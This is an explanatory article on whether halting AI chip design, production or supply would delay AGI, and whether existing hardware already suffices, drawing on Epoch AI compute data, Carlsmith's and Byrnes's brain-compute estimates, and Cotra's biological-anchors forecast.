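# Would Stopping Hardware Progress Delay AGI, and Is Current Hardware Already Enough?

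## What would a stop to hardware progress stop?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that the usual definitions don't specify whether such a system must surpass everyone, the top tenth of people or only the median person. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps public databases of AI chips and models, is the source of much of the evidence on how fast AI's supply of computing grows.

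Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, known as timelines, depend heavily on hardware, because AI systems have so far improved largely as developers trained them with more computing power. This suggests that people who want more time to prepare for AGI could delay it by stopping chips from improving or factories from making them. The length of the delay would depend on how much progress relies on new hardware and whether the chips already in data centres are enough for AGI. But "stopping hardware progress" can mean several different things, some of which would leave most of the growth in computing power untouched.

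### What the chips do, and how many there are

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 2 × 10^15 low-precision (8-bit) operations per second.

AI developers use chips in three ways. Training compute goes into producing a model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 running at peak speed would need about 8,000 years to do that much computation. Inference compute goes into running a finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas, as when researchers train a dozen small models with different designs to see which learns fastest.

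The final training run is often the smaller part of a laboratory's research budget. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments. A developer with a fixed number of chips can therefore still move computing from one use to another. In 2025, OpenAI could have roughly doubled its research computing by switching off its products, though the loss of revenue would have been ruinous.

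Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations, so that they can be added up. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, that perhaps 16 million of these were running, and that the stock had tripled within the year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a 2.6-fold increase between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Since sales up to mid-2025 were about 12 million H100e, the total a year later should have been about 31 million.

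If all of these chips could work together at a third of their peak speed, they would need about seven hours to perform as many operations as were used to train Grok 4. Nobody could link them that way, and most are in use for other things, but the comparison shows roughly how much computing power would remain if production stopped.

Given how fast sales have grown, chips shipped in the last two years also make up most of the computing power that exists. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues used Epoch AI's figures to project a rise from about 20 million chips to about 200 million by the end of 2028. A halt now would mainly prevent this future growth.

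### Four different stops

A design freeze, in which chips stop getting better but factories keep making them, would take effect slowly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. The figure rises when buyers adopt a design, which may be well after engineers have finished it. Nvidia has only recently begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, so if designs froze today, the whole switch to Rubin would still be ahead. Performance per dollar might also rise if Nvidia, which earns a high margin on its chips, had to lower its prices.

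A design freeze would probably hurt inference more than training. In the year to mid-2026, the stock's raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its estimated capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. The difference came from design improvements: larger and faster memory, quicker links between chips and support for lower-precision arithmetic. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), cautions that these capacities are modelled, and that in a test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered about half of what Epoch AI's index predicted. The next gain also looks smaller. The GB300 has eight times the modelled inference capacity of the older H200, whereas the first Rubin platform should raise capacity by a further factor of about 2.2.

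A production halt goes further: no one makes new AI chips of any design, though existing ones stay in use. Computing capacity would still grow for a while, because chips take time to install. If chips start running three months after they are sold, a halt at the end of 2025 would have left about 4 million H100e sold but not yet running, enough to raise operating capacity by a quarter. After that, capacity would shrink as chips failed. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though how many is disputed, and early losses would probably be modest because the stock is so new.

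A production halt would also not stop an individual developer from growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other workloads. A leading laboratory with enough money could therefore expand several-fold by outbidding other users for existing chips.

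A compute freeze would stop growth in the total computing available to AI developers, which would require limits on both chip manufacture and access to chips. A lasting freeze would need a little production to replace chips that wear out. Developers could still train new models, run old ones and do research with the computing they have, and one developer could still grow at another's expense. Ending the growth of spending would not be enough for a freeze because, as Epoch AI notes, flat investment in chips and data centres can go on enlarging the stock for years.

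The most severe measure is a compute cut, in which governments or companies reduce the computing power available to developers, for instance by shutting data centres. Recent growth has been so fast that even a large cut undoes only a short period of it. At 2.6-fold growth a year, halving the stock returns it to its size about nine months earlier. A cut also leaves trained models, published algorithms and researchers' knowledge in place, unless another measure deals with them.

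### Where the growth in training compute comes from

In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, training compute is the product of four factors: the length of the run, the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. The last has changed little. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of the other three, using the most compute-intensive models since 2018.

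| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | about 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | about 33% |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6, a little under the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because the records for many models lack some of the figures. Growth has been faster for frontier language models alone, at fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

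For a buyer, price-performance, the number of operations a dollar of hardware buys, is a better measure than speed per chip, because a chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive adds nothing to what a budget can buy. It gives a similar result. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year while training compute has risen fivefold, so compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar. On these figures, better price-performance accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the growth in training compute, and extra spending accounts for the rest.

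An illustration with round numbers may help. Let training compute grow about fourfold a year, with a factor of 1.4 from better chips and 2.9 from more chips and longer runs. A design freeze removes the 1.4. Because the factors multiply, their shares add up only in logarithms:

ln 2.9 ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 2.9) = 1.065 ÷ 1.401 ≈ 0.76

So about 76% of the growth survives. After five years the largest training runs would have grown about 200-fold instead of 1,100-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take six and a half years instead of five. (This is a delay in the size of training runs. A delay in AGI is another matter, and depends on what algorithms do in the meantime.)

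The example assumes that spending and run lengths keep rising as before, and both assumptions look doubtful. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and may not keep rising. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months around 2027 and judges longer runs uneconomic. If runs stopped lengthening and the other two trends in the table held, better chips would supply about 40% of the remaining growth, and a design freeze would have a correspondingly larger effect. However, developers might respond to a freeze with longer runs, because they would gain less by waiting to start on better chips.

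### Algorithms and effective compute

Physical computing is only part of what makes a model good. Algorithmic progress is improvement in software that lets a model reach the same performance with less computing. If a model needs 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training to reach a certain exam score, and a year later a better method gets a new model to the same score with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the algorithms have become three times as efficient.

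Effective compute is the amount of physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the developer in this example also has four times as much physical computing after a year, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. A compute freeze removes the factor of four, but the factor of three may remain, so about 44% of the growth in effective compute (again in logarithms) could continue without new hardware.

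One of the main disagreements in this subject is how much a hardware freeze would slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI lists three possible sources of that progress. Some improvements are theoretical insights that developers can adopt at once, some work only at large scale and must wait for enough hardware, and some come from experiments that themselves use a lot of computing. If the first kind dominates, algorithms would keep improving at nearly the old rate during a freeze, but if the other two dominate, a freeze would slow software progress too, and the simple multiplication above would understate its effect.

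Efficiency is also easy to confuse with price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year. That fall can reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms, so it doesn't measure how fast software would improve if hardware stopped improving.

### Enough hardware for what?

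When people say that existing hardware is already enough for AGI, they may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest claim is that existing chips could run an AGI if someone supplied the finished program. This claim is about inference, so the relevant quantities are operations per second and memory. Comparisons with the human brain mostly address this claim.

A stronger claim is that existing chips could train an AGI, given the right method. Whether they could depends on the total number of operations a developer can perform within a tolerable time, say several months. A system that takes little compute to run could still take an enormous amount to train.

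The strongest claim is that existing chips are enough to discover how to build an AGI. The compute needed for that includes every experiment, even the failed ones, and nobody can calculate it in advance because nobody knows how many attempts the discovery will take. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, shows how much discovering a method can differ from reusing it. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100e could now carry out dozens of training runs on GPT-4's scale at the same time. But those runs would repeat a known method, so their total would leave out the compute used in the years of trial and error that produced it.

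The four stops bear on these claims differently. If existing chips can already run and train an AGI, neither a design freeze nor a production halt would take that ability away, at least until the chips wear out. They could delay AGI only by slowing the search for the method. In the meantime, the chips would form what writers on AI call a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that developers could use as soon as they had the missing algorithm.

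## Can today's chips match the human brain?

The human brain is the only known system that does the full range of human cognitive work, and it has about 100 billion neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts. The brain does a finite amount of computing, so if a computer can do what a brain does, some finite number of operations per second must be enough to run an AGI. If we can estimate that number, we can compare it with the speed of a chip.

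An estimate of the brain's computing power shows how much would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compares making one to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer. A less efficient design might need more, so the estimate doesn't predict how much computing power the first AGI will use.

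The argument also needs several assumptions. Ordinary computers must be able to perform the brain's cognitive tasks, which most scientists accept and Carlsmith assumes without defending. The machine must match the brain's performance, but it need not be conscious or work the way a brain does. The chips must have enough memory, and move data quickly enough, to keep their arithmetic units busy. Finally, someone must have the right program, which is the largest assumption. The resources needed to obtain that program by training are a separate question.

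### Carlsmith's estimate

Neurons communicate through spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a fibre and cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse has a weight, which sets how strongly a spike pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. Carlsmith's main approach, the mechanistic method, counts these events and estimates the FLOP needed to model each one. A cell's internal processes can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

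The core of the estimate is a product of three numbers:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The synapse count is based on 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The spike rate is lower than many older estimates assumed, mainly because energy limits how often neurons can spike. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes a second, and that a rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. One FLOP per spike corresponds to the simplest model, in which a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The figure of 100 allows for complications, such as a synapse's effect rising and fading over some milliseconds.

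Carlsmith then adds the cost of deciding when each neuron fires. A very simple neuron model needs about 100 FLOP/s and a detailed one about a million, so 10^11 neurons again need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He budgets up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the slow adjustment of the synapses. He judges that other signals, such as hormone-like messenger chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, add little because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted. The agreement between these ranges is weak evidence, since Carlsmith rounded heavily and chose the upper figures partly to leave a safety margin.

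The true number could lie well outside the range. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, it would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, which Carlsmith calculates would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. However, a smaller network might predict the output equally well, and predicting everything a neuron does may take much more computation than doing only the useful part of it.

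Carlsmith thinks the reasons to expect a lower number are stronger. He applies the mechanistic method to a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, as if nobody knew how it worked. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors switching up to 10^9 times a second, so counting one FLOP per switch gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14. The method therefore overestimates the chip's computing power about 200,000-fold, and counting synapses could overestimate the brain's in the same way.

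His other methods give a wide spread.

| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional (retina) | Cost of detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional (retina) | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Cost of classifying images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
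| Communication | Message traffic between neurons | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase information | about 10^21 |

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation that job needs to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 10^9 calculations a second. He assumed a million output fibres, each needing ten rounds of edge or motion detection a second at 100 calculations a round. Newer models meant to reproduce the retina's actual spikes need at least 10,000 times as much computation. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts from an image classifier that needs 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. He then has to guess what share of the cortex does comparable work and how much computation a fully human-level classifier would need. He calls these numbers made up, and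 questions whether it makes sense to say that a classifier does some fraction of the cortex's work.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. At body temperature, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An 8-bit operation on an ordinary chip erases at least eight bits, which gives roughly 10^21 operations a second. This isn't a strict ceiling, because a brain could in theory compute without erasing much, but several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith they expected the true requirement to be far lower.

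Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. His sources may also favor low estimates, because the experts who agreed to talk to him were not a representative sample.

### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues for a lower estimate of the computing power needed in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the time, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. AGI that could run on a gaming PC would be very hard to regulate.

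This claim differs from a forecast about the first AGI in two ways. Byrnes uses "human-level" to mean able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a much higher standard than doing a skilled person's work. He also assumes researchers have had about three years to make the program efficient after the method becomes widely known.

He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and takes the low end of most ranges. He finds the evidence for 10^14 synapses stronger than the evidence for 10^15, a figure he traces partly to an unexplained number in a talk. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike. These choices give about 10^13 FLOP/s. He would then cut the figure by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for silicon without imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply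 two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes vastly longer. He therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

Byrnes doesn't derive the factor of 100, but in December 2025 he added an example that suggests how large such a gap can be. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's emulator, which aimed to copy the console perfectly, struggled to keep up on a 3,000-megahertz PC, while rougher emulators ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The perfect copy therefore needed a clock speed about 120 times higher. However, the programmers who wrote the rougher emulators knew how the console worked, and nobody knows how the brain works.

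He also argued that an adult stores no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or roughly 10 gigabytes (GB), even though the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a large language model: grammar, vocabulary and general facts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, might compress to 100 GB and contain 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. If so, that tenth of the cortex would hold about 1 GB, and the whole cortex about 10 GB. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also comes to about 10 GB.

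Byrnes suggests that the brain might need a thousand synapses for each bit because synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex also seems to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a program can learn this once and apply it everywhere.

In June 2024 Byrnes made two corrections. A reader had pointed to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Those books might take up only 3 GB as compressed text, but the example made a limit of 10 GB look doubtful, and Byrnes now prefers 100 GB. He also conceded that he had confused the amount of useful information in a brain with the brain's capacity to hold information. A system that is still learning may need much spare capacity to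 keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. He left both probabilities unchanged because he thought that his other estimates had left some slack and that a running AGI would rarely need to update those hypotheses.

### Operations, memory and bandwidth

To run a program at a given speed, a chip needs enough operations per second, enough memory to hold the program's data, and enough memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and the arithmetic units. The table uses 8-bit operations, a precision Carlsmith guesses would be adequate. The RTX 5090 is the 4090's successor, and the figures for the GB300, a data-centre chip, are for one processor.

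| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | about 7 × 10^14 | 24 GB | 1 TB/s |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | about 8 × 10^14 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| H100 (data centre) | about 2 × 10^15 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| GB300 (data centre) | about 5 × 10^15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

Both gaming cards comfortably exceed Byrnes's figure of 10^14 operations per second but fall slightly short of Carlsmith's 10^15. (Byrnes credits the 4090 with only 8.3 × 10^13, its speed at a higher precision.) One H100 reaches 10^15 at half its peak speed, and one GB300 at a fifth. In 2020, reaching 10^15 would have taken ten V100s, at roughly $10,000 each. The top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10^17 FLOP/s, would take about 20 GB300s or 120 RTX 5090s.

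The gaming cards are more likely to fall short on memory. Byrnes's original figure of 10 GB fits on either card, but his revised upper limit of 100 GB would need five RTX 4090s or four RTX 5090s. One card may still be enough, since the actual requirement could be well below that limit, but the revision reduces the margin more than his unchanged 75% would suggest. A single GB300 has almost three times the memory needed for 100 GB.

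An RTX 4090 has enough memory bandwidth to read 10 GB of stored knowledge 100 times a second, or 100 GB ten times a second. Byrnes thinks human thought needs less bandwidth than this, because people don't search their whole memory for every idea. Someone may fail to connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, and then remember it at once. Most knowledge seems to go unused until another thought brings it to mind, and a program that worked the same way would need to read only a little of its stored knowledge at a time.

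The world's total stock of chips leaves much more room for error. The roughly 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 can together perform at most about 6 × 10^22 operations per second. Counting operations alone, they could run 60 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 600,000 at 10^17. Even at 10^21, which Carlsmith thinks is very probably too high, they could run about 60. There is serious doubt about whether one gaming card can run an AGI, but it would be surprising if all existing chips together could not.

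### Would brain-like computing suit a GPU?

Gaming cards and most AI data centres use graphics processing units (GPUs), which reach their peak speeds only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, in which few entries are zero. The brain is sparse, in that few neurons fire at any moment and each connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. A reader who replied to Byrnes argued that this difference eliminates the apparent surplus. Because a GPU would have to process the missing connections as zeros, 10^14 synapses would become at least 10^15 table entries. Updating them 100 times a second would take 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

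The same reader thought memory traffic would become a bottleneck even sooner. A GPU running many copies of a model at once can fetch a weight from memory and use it for all of them. But a single brain-like system uses each weight only once per fetch, so it needs about one byte of traffic per operation. At 10^14 operations a second, that is 100 terabytes (TB) a second, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can supply.

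Storage is also a problem. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 TB. Another reader, assuming a slightly smaller brain, arrived at 68 TB and concluded that hardware would run out of memory long before it ran out of computing power. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store the 10,000 TB of synaptic weights in his brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

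If all these objections are right, and a program has to represent every synapse, one brain would need about 20 GB300s for its operations, 13 for its bandwidth and 350 for its storage (or about 120, 56 and 3,100 RTX 5090s). Byrnes's claim about gaming PCs would then be wrong, but AGI would still be within reach of existing data centres, since 350 GB300s fill about five of Nvidia's standard racks. At 80 GB per H100-equivalent, the world's stock could hold the synapses of about 25,000 brains, though linking the chips quickly enough would be a separate problem.

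Byrnes replies that a program doesn't have to represent every synapse, because the synapses hold far less information than their number suggests. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft of his post, objected that compressing the information might save memory but greatly increase the number of operations needed to use it. Byrnes tests this objection on GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, while the brain's language areas use ten times as much in the 0.3 seconds it takes to have a thought. If compact storage greatly increased the number of operations, GPT-3 should have needed more of them than the brain.

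The comparison depends on equating one pass through GPT-3 with one human thought, which is little more than a guess. The reader who raised the sparsity objection recalculated both sides and found them roughly equal. The reader also noted that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the text or less, and suggested that its huge number of synapses makes this possible. Byrnes attributes the difference to the brain's learning methods. If the reader is right, an AGI that had to learn new subjects as quickly as a person might need much more memory than one that only used what it already knew.

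### Is the brain too intricate to copy?

Byrnes mostly rejects the view that computers will remain much less efficient than brains for a long time because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine the brain's design. He agrees that human intelligence depends on some finely tuned structure, but thinks a small team could find enough of it by trial and error. He is also sceptical of the opposite view, that programs will eventually be vastly more efficient than brains because evolution did little to make brains good at writing code or inventing technology. He guesses that dropping functions an AGI doesn't need, such as smell, would make it about twice as efficient.

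The record of brain simulation gives the pessimists some support. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reports that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like a real worm across a wide range of situations. In a 2017 experiment, Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor of the kind found in early home computers. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods did not reveal how it processed information.

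These failures have little to do with a shortage of computing power. The worm's nervous system is tiny, and its modellers mainly lack knowledge of how its neurons behave. The failures are therefore evidence about how hard it is to discover the program, and much weaker evidence about the hardware needed to run it. But difficulty in discovering the program could still raise the hardware requirement. Byrnes thinks the most likely way for his estimate to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more is that researchers miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient, build AGI anyway by using far more computing power, and still haven't found the principle years later.

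### A 1995 home computer or a supercomputer?

The lowest estimate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety. In a dialogue with the researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he would not be surprised if the best humans could eventually do was run AGI on a home computer from 1995, though getting close to that might take a hundred or a thousand years.

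Byrnes could find no written argument for either claim, but he found an objection to the first. Processing live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is more than a 286 could manage. Even a modest picture of 640 by 480 pixels, refreshed 25 times a second, contains almost eight million pixels a second, and a 286 ran at around ten million clock cycles a second. So a 286 could not see as people do, but this doesn't rule out general intelligence, which blind people also have.

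Memory seems a stronger objection. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to be enough. The blog post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* works out a similar limit for smaller machines. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes about 76,000 bytes, more than the memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. Even 512 kilobytes would hold only about 5,000 words if each came with the hundred or so numbers that language programs typically use to represent its meaning. A 1995 home computer typically had several megabytes, so the calculation doesn't settle Yudkowsky's second claim. The fact that nobody has yet built an AGI on such a machine doesn't settle it either, because he allowed centuries for the attempt.

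Forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration. When Byrnes wrote in January 2023, the median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his upper bound. In the comments there, he found only one specific argument for such high numbers, which was that evolution should have brought the brain close to the physical limit on energy per operation. Byrnes answers that neurons spend much of their energy carrying signals from one place to another, which involves no calculation.

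He also suggests that the forecasters may have been picturing a different kind of machine. Their question required less ability than von Neumann had, and a developer might reach that level with a much larger version of an existing language model, without discovering any of the brain's more efficient methods. Such an AGI could indeed need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the peak output of about 60 GB300s.

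## How much computing would it take to train AGI?

Biology is a poorer guide to how much computing it takes to train an AGI than to how much it takes to run one, because people disagree about what counts as the brain's training run. It could be one childhood, in which a brain learns from experience, or the whole of evolution, which produced a brain able to learn. The estimate based on evolution is about 10^17 times the one based on childhood.

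The best-known estimates come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote while a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated the computing needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. TAI isn't quite AGI, since a system could transform the economy while lacking some human abilities. All her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020.

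### From a childhood to all of evolution

Each of her six "anchors" turns a biological quantity into a number of operations. The smallest is the computing a brain does while its owner grows up. Cotra assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and that a person takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The largest is everything that animal brains have computed since neurons first appeared, roughly 10^16 seconds ago. Her typical ancestor is about as simple as a nematode worm, with 10^21 individuals alive at any time:

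10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Three of the anchors in between start from a neural network of roughly the brain's size. Cotra assumes that it needs 10^16 FLOP/s to think at human speed, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Existing networks suggest that one this fast would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. She then estimates training compute as:

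operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The seconds per data point, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, measure how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to master new professions might need months or years of experience for each data point. Cotra couldn't narrow this down, so she used three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. The shortest gives about 10^31 FLOP, which corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 data points.

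The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. It has 750 million, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes, which is much easier than searching among whole brains. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size were what mattered, in 2020 a developer could have trained a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games quickly for about $2 million, and nobody had managed it.

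| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight | All existing chips, 2020 algorithms | All existing chips, algorithms 729 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime (adjusted) | 10^28 | 5% | 6 days | 11 minutes |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 16 years | 8 days |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 5,000 years | 6.5 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 50,000 years | 65 years |
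| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 160 million years | 220,000 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 160 billion years | 220 million years |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. The last two columns apply her medians to the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, as if someone could link them all and run them at a third of their peak speed. The final column also assumes that algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year for six years, and that every anchor benefits equally.

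On these assumptions, existing chips are more than enough for the two anchors that need the least computing and far too few for the two that need the most. Fitting the 65 years needed for the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely, into a nine-month run would take a further 90-fold gain in efficiency, or about four more years of progress at the same rate. A developer with only a tenth of the chips would need another two years. Even without new hardware, this anchor would therefore be within reach unless algorithmic progress slowed sharply.

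### What the lifetime figure tells us

Developers passed the original figure of 10^24 FLOP years ago. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, had the largest training run of 2019, at about 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run had reached around 10^25 FLOP by 2023, and that Grok 4, in 2025, used 500 lifetimes' worth. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, those of mid-2026 used around 2,500 lifetimes' worth.

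Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took more than even the top of that range. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at a third of peak speed could perform 10^24 operations, the middle of the range on a log scale, in about four hours. So if someone found a method that learned as efficiently as a child's brain, a shortage of computing would not stop them from using it.

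Passing the figure doesn't show that anyone has such a method. Cotra pointed out that GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play, but neither came close to a person's general ability. Babies may also be born with some knowledge of faces, objects and the structure of language, which a model would have to learn or its designers would have to build in. When people have copied nature's products, manufacturing the copy has typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as growing the original. For these reasons she raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27.

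She then raised it again, to 10^28, using an argument from markets. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train. If a somewhat larger run could have produced transformative AI, some rich company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted everything up to 10^27. This reasoning works well for methods that companies already know, but it is weak evidence of how much computing an undiscovered method would need, since no company can pay for a run it doesn't know how to set up.

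### From a requirement to a date

To estimate a date, the model compares these requirements with the computing a developer could afford. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that the affordable amount is the money available for a training run, multiplied by the operations each dollar buys and by the improvement in algorithms since 2020. Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years until they had grown a millionfold, and that spending could reach 1% of the largest economy's annual output. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of her weighted distribution below that year's affordable amount.

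Cotra's model gave a probability of about 46% by 2050, according to Rose Hadshar, who compared it with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Cotra's own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022. When Hadshar replaced three of Cotra's inputs with those of the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, the model gave only 35% by 2070. Cotra and the superforecasters disagreed about prices, spending and algorithms, not about the biology.

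Cotra's model was most wrong about algorithms, the part she said she had spent the least time on. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the forecast with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Updated with the newer data, her model gives AGI in about 2030.

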